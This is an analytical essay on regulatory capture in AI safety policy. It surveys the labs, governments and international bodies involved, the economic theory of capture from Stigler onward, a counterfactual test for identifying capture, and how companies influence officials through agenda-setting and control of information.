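# Regulatory capture, the incentives of AI companies and international coordination on AI safety

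## Who makes the rules for advanced AI, and who tries to shape them

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the public rules that govern it against the public interest. One argument about international AI safety is that the companies building the most capable AI systems influence their own governments' rules, sometimes in ways that leave the public worse off, and that this makes it harder for governments to agree on safety rules with one another. In this argument, competition gives the companies a reason to seek influence, and it gets fiercer when governments fail to agree.

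Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but there is no agreed threshold for what counts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a survey by a mainly Beijing-based writing group, defines it by capability alone. Lawmakers mostly define it by the number of computing operations used to train a model, but they set different thresholds. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the European Union's strictest duties start at a tenth of the figure that California and New York use, so a model can count as frontier AI in the EU but not in either state.

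### The parties

The companies with the most at stake are the labs that develop frontier AI, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Safety rules can determine which tests a lab runs before it releases a model, what it publishes about the results, and whether a government may stop the release. Labs also propose rules themselves. OpenAI published a blueprint for a US federal framework on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that this was one day after a White House executive order on AI security, and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing by outside parties and for a government power to block unsafe models. Reading such a proposal is not enough to tell whether it serves the public, the company or both.

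Large technology firms overlap with the labs. Google owns Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon have invested in labs and sell them computing power, and Meta and Alibaba build their own models. For firms of this size, AI safety rules are one of many concerns, including privacy law, merger control and tax.

Chipmakers such as Nvidia sell the processors that labs use to train AI models. Export controls limit their sales by barring shipments of advanced chips to certain countries. Amodei wants tighter controls, which would lose chipmakers customers, so a lab and its supplier can ask the same official for opposite policies.

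Investors own shares in all of these firms, so they gain or lose with the rules. Smith et al. (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, connected a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares with the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Share prices fall for many reasons, however, and the timing alone does not show that regulation was the cause. Trade associations lobby for many firms at once, which lets a company promote a position without putting its name to it.

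Legislators write the laws, and those in Washington are now debating AI. Two Democrats are competing to lead the Senate from January 2027. Hickenlooper (2026), a senator from Colorado, wrote to both that the Senate was acting too slowly and suggested a select committee on AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen, one of the two, responded with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies.

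Regulators apply the laws. The European AI Office does this for frontier models in the EU, and the Cyberspace Administration of China issues many of China's AI rules. The United States has no single regulator for frontier AI, but it has a government testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Staff at these institutes test models for dangerous abilities, but they do not write binding rules, and their access depends largely on the labs' consent. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, and CSIS points out that the June 2026 executive order kept such access voluntary.

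Standards bodies write the technical documents that laws refer to. Civil society includes advocacy groups, trade unions, think tanks and academics, who argue about access to lawmakers as well as about the rules. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) objected that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023.

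These groups do not always divide into industry against everyone else. When two members of the House of Representatives released a draft AI law in June 2026, industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and many of the same academics and advocates gave regulators their views on all the American, European and international frameworks it compared. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill, then led a working group on the EU's code for AI developers, and now co-chairs a UN scientific panel. People from poorer countries had almost no part in writing these frameworks.

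### Where the rules come from

Binding rules come mainly from national law. China regulates by topic, with separate measures for generative AI services, the labelling of AI-made content and chatbots that imitate people. South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. The US Congress was still debating several frontier AI bills in early December 2026. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, went to House committees in July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would create government-licensed organisations to check large developers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

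That last provision matters because American states have moved first. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law. Pre-emption means that a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. The House draft of June 2026 included a three-year version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Pre-emption can replace fifty different sets of state rules with one strong national set, but it can also remove some state rules without replacing them.

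The EU AI Act binds any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Its duties for frontier models are broad, so a separate, voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail.

Companies also make voluntary commitments, and most frontier safety policy works this way for now. Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and an industry alliance organised a similar pledge in China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which had guidance from over 100 independent experts, surveys the field for governments. According to CADE Project's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but few jurisdictions have begun to put risk management into law.

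Technical standards are less visible. A standard explains how to do something, such as test a model for security flaws, in enough detail for engineers to follow, and a law can then require companies to meet it. Hadfield and Clark argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that almost all governments regulating AI have turned to standards organisations because legislatures cannot translate legal demands into technical ones fast enough. They call this problem the "technical deficit". They argued that relying on standards organisations creates a "democratic deficit", because private experts, rather than elected officials, decide how much risk to accept and for what benefit. Clark works at Anthropic, and the article promotes private regulators licensed by governments as a remedy. The worry about private experts would apply to some degree to that remedy too.

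International summits produce declarations without legal force. The series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI risk, and continued in Seoul, Paris and India. The word "safety" dropped out of the titles, with Paris hosting an "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026.

The United Nations came later and has wider membership. Its scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, meant to give member states a shared evidence base, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Days later, participants from nearly 170 states attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and delegations disagreed on what to discuss. The EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their statements in human rights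 law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Outside the UN, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai the same month to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Why countries would coordinate, and on what

Suppose country A requires labs to check, before release, whether a model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and country B requires nothing. A lab in B then releases a model whose weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, can be downloaded and run by anyone, including people in A. A's citizens now face the risk that its legislators wanted to remove, while its labs still bear the cost and delay of testing. The legislators may wonder whether the rule is worth keeping.

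*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a collective-action problem, in which institutions that favour stronger safeguards fear losing ground to others that move faster. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds the danger of safe havens, places with weak rules from which badly behaved AI agents could operate. How much countries depend on each other's rules varies with the harm. A biased hiring tool mostly hurts people where employers use it, and a single country can ban it at home, but a pathogen or a cyberattack can spread across borders.

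International coordination, in the sense that matters for the argument, means countries adopting matching or mutually binding safety rules that each would find costly to adopt alone. It could have four components:

- Shared tests would let officials in one country rely on results from another. Government testing institutes formed an international network that first met in November 2024, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents their joint work as a possible foundation for international monitoring.
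- Incident reporting would oblige governments to warn one another when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests the international scale for nuclear events as a model for classifying AI risks in common terms.
- Limits on development would stop labs from building or releasing certain systems. Hickenlooper, for instance, asked the Senate to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance their own abilities without human direction.
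- Verification would let each country check that the others comply. *Advancing a Global Framework* points to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, an uneven pair of models, since the chemical convention has an inspectorate and the biological one has never had a formal verification system.

Some of these components require governments to give up much more than others. A government gives up little by sharing a test method, but a great deal by forbidding its own labs to build something if a rival country does not do the same. Governments have so far done more of what requires little sacrifice. The World Internet Conference survey rated 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing test methods, but fewer than 30 per cent had them for warning other countries of risks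 and running joint exercises. The ratings are the writing group's own judgements, and the survey's contributors include employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, so the figures are best treated as rough.

Countries can coordinate without identical laws by recognising each other's tests, which Hadfield and Clark call mutual recognition. Supporters of coordination also disagree about which countries to include. The UN bodies are open to every state, while Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would align their safety rules, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, in the hope that the rest of the world eventually joins. The Chinese government could see an agreement that achieves his aims as exclusion.

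### The claim in four premises

The argument about capture and coordination rests on four premises:

1. AI companies want to influence the rules and are able to.
2. Some of that influence produces rules that go against the public interest.
3. Such national outcomes make international agreement weaker or less likely.
4. Competition among labs strengthens the drive to influence, and failed coordination strengthens competition.

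Each premise can fail independently. Companies may lobby hard without changing policy, because legislators fear voters more or because labs and chipmakers lobby for opposite things. Companies may also get what they want without doing harm. A lab might press for safety tests that the public would want anyway, or for a law that legislators would have passed without lobbying.

A government's adoption of a bad rule at industry's urging does not by itself show how it will act internationally. It might still sign a good treaty, or refuse one because of a military rivalry that companies played no part in. Firms that sell worldwide may also prefer one international rule to dozens of national ones. If so, their influence could push governments towards agreement.

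The premise about competition is that competition makes labs lobby harder and that labs race faster without a treaty. Either part could be false. Labs might compete fiercely for customers without lobbying any harder, or they might race at the same speed with or without a treaty because their closest rivals are in the same country and under the same law. If both parts are true, capture, failed agreements and competition reinforce one another, and the problem grows until something interrupts it. Otherwise, the first three premises still imply that lobbying leads to weaker agreements, but without this feedback loop.

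Someone can find every step of the argument plausible and still doubt that all of them are true. If they give each of the first three premises a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, they should give all three together only about a 34 per cent chance.

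## What counts as regulatory capture

An AI rule that pleases a large lab could be a good rule, an honest mistake or the product of capture. Telling which requires knowing what would have served the public better and what lawmakers would have done without companies' influence. Scholars have disagreed for more than fifty years about how much of this one must prove before calling a rule captured.

### How the idea developed

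In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists and historians described how American industries manipulated the agencies that supervised them. The economist George Stigler then supplied a theory in the article that made the idea famous. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", according to Carrigan and Coglianese's chapter on its legacy, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

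Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), proposed that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can force people to pay and to obey, which no company can, and an industry can profit from this power in four ways. The government can give it money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (as butter producers wanted with margarine), or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to cash, because new entrants would claim a share of the cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies, but refiners would have had to share a subsidy with any new refinery.

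Stigler thought voters would reject the oil quota if they knew the facts and could vote on it directly. But voting on every issue would take too much time, so they leave decisions to representatives. Each voter also loses too little from any one policy to study it closely, while a company with a lot at stake has good reason to give money to campaigns.

For evidence, Stigler looked at American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. The two competed mainly over short distances. If railroads influenced the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had stricter limits, and they did. States with more trucks on farms and better roads had looser limits. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

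Carrigan and Coglianese point out that the same pattern could arise without capture. Rail hauls may be long where few people live, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have chosen similar limits. Stigler's data could not rule this out. Later events also went against his stronger claims. From the late 1970s the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing the kind of barriers he thought industries would keep, and it adopted environmental and consumer rules that industries opposed. By then the economist Sam Peltzman had revised the theory. In his 1976 model, a regulator seeks support from both consumers and industry, so neither gets everything it wants.

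Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed this work along with newer models that treat capture as a problem of information. These models include a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, the agency can find them out, and the legislature relies on the agency's reports. The firm can therefore gain by rewarding the agency for withholding what it finds. A later article, *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, paraphrases Dal Bó's definition as a process in which firms influence and manipulate the authorities that supposedly supervise them. This definition depends heavily on the word "manipulate", but the paraphrase doesn't explain how to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Dal Bó also judged that evidence on the causes and effects of capture was scarce.

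Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wanted much stricter standards for proving capture. They argued that Stigler and his followers inferred a law's purpose from whom it helped. Every rule redistributes money, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss compare this to convicting a son of murder because he quarrelled with his father a few days before the father's death, when the quarrel is only a reason to investigate him.

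In their definition, capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Someone who alleges it should do three things:

- Set out an account of the public interest that opponents could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted in order to bring this about, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

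Few famous examples meet this standard. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railroad commission. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would adopt the railroads' views as it aged. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture occurred. The case that Carpenter and Moss consider strongest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, as Stigler noted, had not let any new major airline start up since the board's creation in 1938. Even there, they think nobody has fully shown that the airlines' own actions caused this.

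### A definition for AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts this literature to AI and defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades a government to do something that benefits the public, or when a government makes a harmful decision without industry influence, even if companies profit from that decision.

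Carpenter and Moss count a case as capture only if the industry knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues require that companies exert influence to get the outcome, but not that they know it to be harmful. If a lab's leaders sincerely believe that only a few licensed companies should train the most capable models, and they persuade a government to adopt a policy that turns out to do more harm than good, Wei and colleagues would call this capture, but Carpenter and Moss would not. The leaders of AI labs often give safety as their reason for supporting a rule, and outsiders have little means of checking what they really think, so a definition that does not depend on motive is easier to apply. It also makes it possible to find capture without accusing anyone of bad faith.

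Wei and colleagues sort the harmful outcomes into three classes:

- Policy content. The rules may be absent or too weak, they may keep new firms out, or they may set product standards that favour particular companies. They may also strike a poor balance between goals, such as safety and justice.
- Enforcement. The law may be sound on paper, while the agency fails to enforce it, makes exceptions for certain companies or pursues some firms more than others.
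- Governance structure. An agency may lack the money to do its job, or may have two missions and carry out only one. Uneven rules may let companies pick the most lenient regulator, and a poor federal law may displace better state laws.

Most of what belongs to the last two classes can't be found by reading statutes alone. A legislature could pass a strict testing law and then give the responsible agency too few staff to carry out the tests. If companies had lobbied against the agency's budget, that would be capture even though they had no influence on the text of the law.

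### Rules that are too weak and rules that keep rivals out

Capture can push policy in two directions. Weak-rule capture leaves rules absent, diluted, delayed or unenforced. Entry-barrier capture produces rules whose costs protect established firms from rivals. Stigler wrote mainly about entry barriers, as did many of his followers. Carpenter and Moss argue that the plausible cases of recent decades have mostly been weak-rule capture, which they call "corrosive capture". They mention two federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions. This is also an early example of pre-emption.

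In public debate about AI, though, "regulatory capture" usually refers only to entry barriers. Wei and colleagues found that most commentators on AI use the term when established companies support strict rules, such as licensing, to block newcomers. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". An opinion article in the Washington Examiner quoted him with approval and objected to Anthropic's support for disclosure laws, new liability and chip export controls. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, likewise warns that leading AI companies often write regulation because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to them for help.

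Stigler's influence is probably part of the reason for this narrow usage. Another part may be that a bill endorsed by a lab gives critics a text to criticise and a company to blame, whereas a bill that died in committee gives them much less to criticise. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. An investor in small AI companies might want lighter rules for the same commercial reason that a large lab might want heavier ones.

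The narrow usage creates a practical problem. If capture only means too much regulation, the remedy is always less regulation, and a company that lobbies successfully against a safety law cannot be guilty of capture. The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mostly that capture would leave AI rules weak or absent. A single law can also be both too weak and too burdensome. For example, a federal statute might replace strict state laws with paperwork that does little for safety but costs a start-up far more, relative to its size, than it costs Google.

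Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objected to the word for a different reason. He argued that big business does not need to capture AI regulations because it "has custody, as the father of the regulations", and he called the result regulatory robbery. The objection makes sense if capture means taking over something others built, as Olney hoped the railroads would do with their commission. But Stigler's theory was about industries that acquire regulation from the start, and the two-part definition covers any kind of influence, including writing the first draft, which is an unusually direct kind.

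Carney's point is therefore mostly about vocabulary. Anyone who calls the result robbery still has to show that the rule harms the public, and authorship alone doesn't show that. It may not even show influence, since if Congress passed something similar to OpenAI's blueprint, it might have been responding to voters who wanted much the same thing.

### Lobbying, corruption, persuasion, ideology and national strategy

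Lobbying is the activity most commonly mistaken for capture. Companies lobby to influence officials, but they do not always succeed. The law professor Cary Coglianese explained in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that outsiders can observe lobbying but not influence, since influence is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done otherwise. The number of lobbyists a company employs therefore measures its effort to influence officials, not its success.

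Corruption is the abuse of office for private gain. A bribe can lead to capture, but a company that bribes an official to speed up a permit it deserved anyway commits a crime without capturing the regulator. Capture can also happen legally. Wei and colleagues omit bribery from their discussion of the United States because they consider it less relevant there than legal forms of influence.

Honest persuasion is harder to separate from capture, since it does change policy. Regulators need companies' technical knowledge, and Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. One test is whether the official would still agree with the company after learning everything the company knows. If so, the company has helped the official make a better decision. If the official agreed only because the company withheld something, the company gained its influence by controlling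 information, even if everything it said was true.

Officials may also agree with an industry because they share its outlook. Someone who has always distrusted regulation may oppose an AI bill without being lobbied. But companies can also shape officials' outlooks. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of research, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour, bringing them into line with the firms they oversee and pushing other views aside. Carpenter and Moss would count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and companies had deliberately worked to bring it about for their own benefit. This standard is hard to meet because officials may not know where their opinions came from.

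Lastly, a government may have its own strategic reasons for wanting powerful AI companies at home, such as military strength or economic growth. The companies want to grow too, so either motive could explain light rules, just as either railroad profits or road safety could explain the truck limits. The best evidence comes from policies that serve one motive but not the other. Export controls on advanced chips are an example, since they may hold back a rival country but reduce chipmakers' sales. If the government keeps the controls despite chipmakers' objections, its motive seems to be strategic. If it relaxes them after heavy lobbying and nothing else has changed, industry influence becomes the more likely explanation.

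### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test is whether the policy would have been different without the industry's influence. It covers only the influence half of the definition. To judge the harm, one must also decide whether the public would have been better off with that other policy.

Suppose each rule had a score for its net benefit to the public, and having no rule scored 0. The invented numbers below illustrate why a policy has to be compared with the one that would have existed without lobbying.

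| Score without lobbying | Score with lobbying | Is it capture? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | Yes, though the rule is still better than none |
| 10 | −3 | Yes, and the public would be better off with no rule |
| −5 | 2 | No, because lobbying improved the rule |
| 10 | 10 | No, because lobbying changed nothing |

Carpenter and Moss distinguish between the situations in the top two rows, and think the milder one is fairly common. Critics who find capture often propose abolishing the rule, but in the top row the public would then lose the remaining 4 points of benefit. In the third row, industry lobbied against a regulator whose plan would have had costs greater than its benefits. Coglianese also discusses lobbying that only counteracts excessive rules, and doubts that "capture" is the right word for it.

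Real policies have no scores, and nobody can observe what would have happened without lobbying. The test still helps identify what kind of evidence would settle a case, as five examples show.

Hiring an engineer from an AI lab does not by itself show that a regulator has been captured, because a hire is not a policy outcome that harms the public. Movement between government and the firms it regulates, known as the revolving door, is a possible route to capture, but the engineer may also be the only person in the office who can tell whether a safety test is any good. To show capture, one would have to find a decision that the engineer swayed in the lab's favour and that left the public worse off, and then argue that someone without ties to the lab would have decided differently. That could be possible if, for example, colleagues had recommended a stricter test and the engineer had overruled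 them.

In the next case, a company changes a rule by presenting true evidence. It shows officials that a compulsory test flags harmless models as dangerous, and they replace the test with a more accurate one. The company influenced the policy, which would have been different without it, but this isn't capture because the new rule is better. Suppose instead that the company ran twelve studies and showed officials only the ten that favoured its position. If this misled them into weakening a test that was working, it would be capture, even if each of the ten studies was accurate.

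A government may also deregulate AI without any company asking it to, because it wants to get ahead of a rival state. Even if the policy is reckless and makes labs a fortune, it is not capture if the government would have done the same without industry influence. However, companies can influence policy without asking for it. Officials may expect a company to respond to regulation by moving its data centres abroad or funding their opponents, even if no one has said so. Carpenter and Moss describe models in which regulators give in to the threat of political or legal retaliation. Companies may also have spent years persuading officials that the rival state was about to overtake their country. Sometimes either lobbying or rivalry alone would have been enough to produce the policy. Under this test, such a policy is not capture, because the government would have deregulated without the lobbying.

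A lab may back a strict rule that helps both itself and the public. Suppose that independent safety testing prevents serious accidents but costs so much that small companies struggle to afford it. The lab gains from its rivals' difficulty. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts Peltzman's examples of such mixed rules in other industries. American drug law requires companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The banking reforms of 2010 had a similar effect on small banks. These side effects do not show capture if the rule is worth having overall. But if officials had planned to offer cheaper tests that were just as good and the lab had talked them out of it, that would be capture, because the public would have lost some competition without gaining any safety.

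Finally, a rule may fail through incompetence alone. The drafters of an AI law might define "frontier model" so badly that no existing model meets the definition. Coglianese lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence as causes of policies that favour some interests over others, and a bad outcome does not by itself show which cause produced it. Companies that played no part in the mistake did not capture the law, even if they benefited from it. But if the drafters made the mistake because companies had lobbied to keep their office short of experts, the incompetence was itself a result of influence.

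### Are AI safety rules especially easy to capture?

In a 2025 article in *AI and Society*, Metcalf raised the concern that AI safety rules may be especially open to capture. One reason for concern is that labs know more about their models than any government does. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that regulators have to guess how a fast-moving technology will develop, and that large technology companies are better organised than the many people who would each be harmed slightly by a bad rule. He expects the companies to end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them.

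Safety also attracts sincere supporters. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers and churchgoers who both favoured bans on selling alcohol. When one group supports a rule for moral reasons and another for profit, politicians find it easier to pass. A lab could let safety campaigners make the public case for a rule that burdens its competitors. An article from the R Street Institute describes regulatory capture as a big danger of regulating AI risk. In addition, the worst harms that safety rules are meant to prevent have not happened yet. If no disaster follows a rule, it is hard to know whether the rule prevented one or was never needed, so a useless rule could survive for a long time.

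Most of these features also help companies that want no rules at all. A lab that knows more than the government can exaggerate a danger or play it down, and it can cite the absence of past disasters to argue that a law is unnecessary. AI safety policy therefore seems open to capture in both directions, and these features give little reason to suspect strict rules more than weak ones. Dickinson instead concludes that it is better to rely on general law, such as liability for harm, than on new statutes for each technology. He may be right for other reasons, but fear of capture is not enough to justify this preference, because deregulation can also result from capture, as Carpenter and Moss stress.

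No one has shown that AI safety rules are more open to capture than, say, rules for medicines or banks. Coglianese notes that no index ranks even existing American agencies by how captured they are.

### Who decides what the public interest is

The most serious objection to the idea of capture is that people disagree about what is good for the public. If capture means policy that goes against the public interest, anyone can apply the term to any policy they dislike. Coglianese observes that people on the left see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while people on the right see it in strict laws that burden small businesses. Reiss (2014) complained that "capture" works as a negative label, and that such labels hinder the clear understanding that good policy needs. In the AI debate, one person may think that delaying a model by six months is a small sacrifice for safety, and another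 that it keeps a useful medical tool from patients. If companies lobby against the delay and win, the two will disagree about whether it was capture, even if they agree on every fact about the lobbying.

Carpenter and Moss accept that the public interest is hard to measure. They mention two common approaches, the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics, without choosing between them. They ask anyone who alleges capture to state and defend an account of the public interest, so that others can argue with it. This does not settle what the public interest is, but it stops people from presenting a disagreement about values as an accusation about influence.

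In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter offered a more concrete standard that treats the laws a legislature has passed as a statement of the public interest. An agency is captured to the extent that industry has moved it away from what the law intended. Courts already compare agencies' decisions with statutes, so there is some experience with the method. It suits AI poorly for now, because in many places people are still fighting over what the statute should say. If companies help to write a weak law and an agency applies it faithfully, the agency will not count as captured under Carpenter's standard. Stigler's examples, including limits on truck weights, were mostly laws passed by legislatures.

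Another reply is to focus on outcomes that people with very different values would all consider bad. Wei and colleagues note that social scientists often cite catastrophic accidents, financial downturns and monopolies. They decline to decide which outcomes of AI policy count as capture, because the goals of AI regulation are contested and sometimes conflict. Focusing on outcomes that almost everyone considers bad is cautious, but it leaves out many ordinary disputes, such as how much a lab should have to publish about its tests.

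The objection is also somewhat weaker because the counterfactual test only compares two policies, so nobody needs to know the ideal rule. Two people might disagree about how many safety tests a lab should run but still agree that the public would lose something if lobbying removed the only test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If they can't agree even on that, it is more honest to report only that a company changed the policy, without calling it "capture".

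None of these replies settles which public's interests count. Suppose a country lets its labs release models with little testing. Its citizens get most of the profits and jobs, while most of the people at risk live abroad. If the labs lobbied for this policy, it is capture when judged by the interests of the world's public, but perhaps not when judged by those of the country's citizens, who may be better off. If the government would have chosen the policy without the lobbying, it is not capture by either standard, but an international agreement will be just as hard to reach.

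## Influence through knowledge, expertise and framing

An official who writes safety rules for AI labs needs to know what the newest models can do, how they behaved in tests and what another test would cost. The labs hold most of this information. If officials can't get it elsewhere, a company can change their decisions by controlling what they learn, without offering anyone money or a job. Information capture is influence gained by controlling what policymakers know, which problems they see and how those problems are framed. It counts as regulatory capture only if the resulting policy harms the public.

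### How companies can steer an official without a bribe

Suppose an official is deciding whether to require labs to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. A company that opposes the requirement can influence the decision at several points without lying.

Companies can influence policy before anyone has looked at evidence, by shaping which problems officials work on. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. The company might hold a workshop on AI risks for legislative staff and spend the day on faked images, after which the staff draft a labelling rule. Nobody is then working on the cyberattack test, even though no one argued against it. Companies can also propose how a problem is measured. One expert complained to Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main measure of AI ethics, when it covers only a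 small part of the problem. Another said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Wei and colleagues point out that technical discussion can also improve rules, so a company that brings up engineering is not necessarily trying to distract anyone.

If the cyberattack test does reach the agenda, the company can choose which results to share. Wei and colleagues call this information management. An official might treat silence as a bad sign, but how bad depends on what else the official knows. If 50 of 100 labs run a test and half of them get bad results, the 25 labs with good results publish them and the other 75 say nothing. Only 25 of the silent labs are hiding a bad result, so an official who assumes the worst about all 75 will be wrong about two-thirds of them. If the official also knew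 which 50 labs had run the test, they could identify every lab with a bad result. A lab with a bad result therefore benefits from not disclosing whether it ran the test.

Experts gave Wei and colleagues less clear-cut examples. OpenAI had published less about its model GPT-4 than about earlier models, at a time when other companies still released such information. Companies also said they had no information about working conditions at the firms that supplied their data, which left officials with no information to demand.

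The opposite tactic is information overload, in which companies send officials more material than they can assess. If 40 companies and associations each submit 50 pages against the cyberattack test, an office with three staff will probably skim them and may conclude that everyone opposes the test.

Officials who can't check a claim often rely on their impression of the person making it. Some of the experts thought that legislators adopted executives' views partly because they wanted to be close to a "cool tech CEO". They also described executives dismissing outside experts as out of date and saying that only people who build AI understand it. News coverage may reinforce this deference to executives. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times in which 67 per cent of quotations came from technology companies and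 6 per cent from civil society. The newspaper tended to present company sources as experts and the others as sceptics.

Some deference is sensible because people in industry often know more. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The former officials gave legislators useful information mixed with points that suited the company. Legislators without expertise could not easily separate the two.

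An official might turn to universities for an independent view, but academics who study large models often need companies' computing power, data or grants. A company can influence research without paying anyone to change their mind. One expert described companies supporting "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". If ten researchers are evenly split over the cyberattack test and a company funds only the five who oppose it, most of the papers may soon oppose it too, even though every author is honest. Such ties are common even among critics of corporate influence. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of them at an academic conference how many had ever had an affiliation with DeepMind, and a large share had.

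### What experts reported in early 2024

These examples come from 17 interviews, one of them with a group, that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were in Europe. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

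The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked them what was missing and which ways mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Form of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture, through funding and other ties | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
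| Status | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

The counts measure how many experts considered something important, not how often it happened or whether it changed any policy. Experts are also more likely to mention agenda-setting when they see it on a printed list than when they have to think of it themselves. More than half of the interviews were with people from civil society, who compete with companies for officials' attention and so have reason to notice and resent companies' influence. Lab employees might have described the same workshops as an attempt to educate legislators who had asked for help.

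The pattern is still informative because the experts mentioned agenda-setting much more often than donations, which many people think of first when they hear that an industry influences politics. The congressional staffers and researchers in the sample also had less at stake than the advocacy groups.

Most of the experts did not believe industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still going on. The experts mostly feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had yet to turn their models into commercial products, so they weren't trying to protect a market. The other said a regulatory barrier hardly matters when a training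 run costs a billion dollars.

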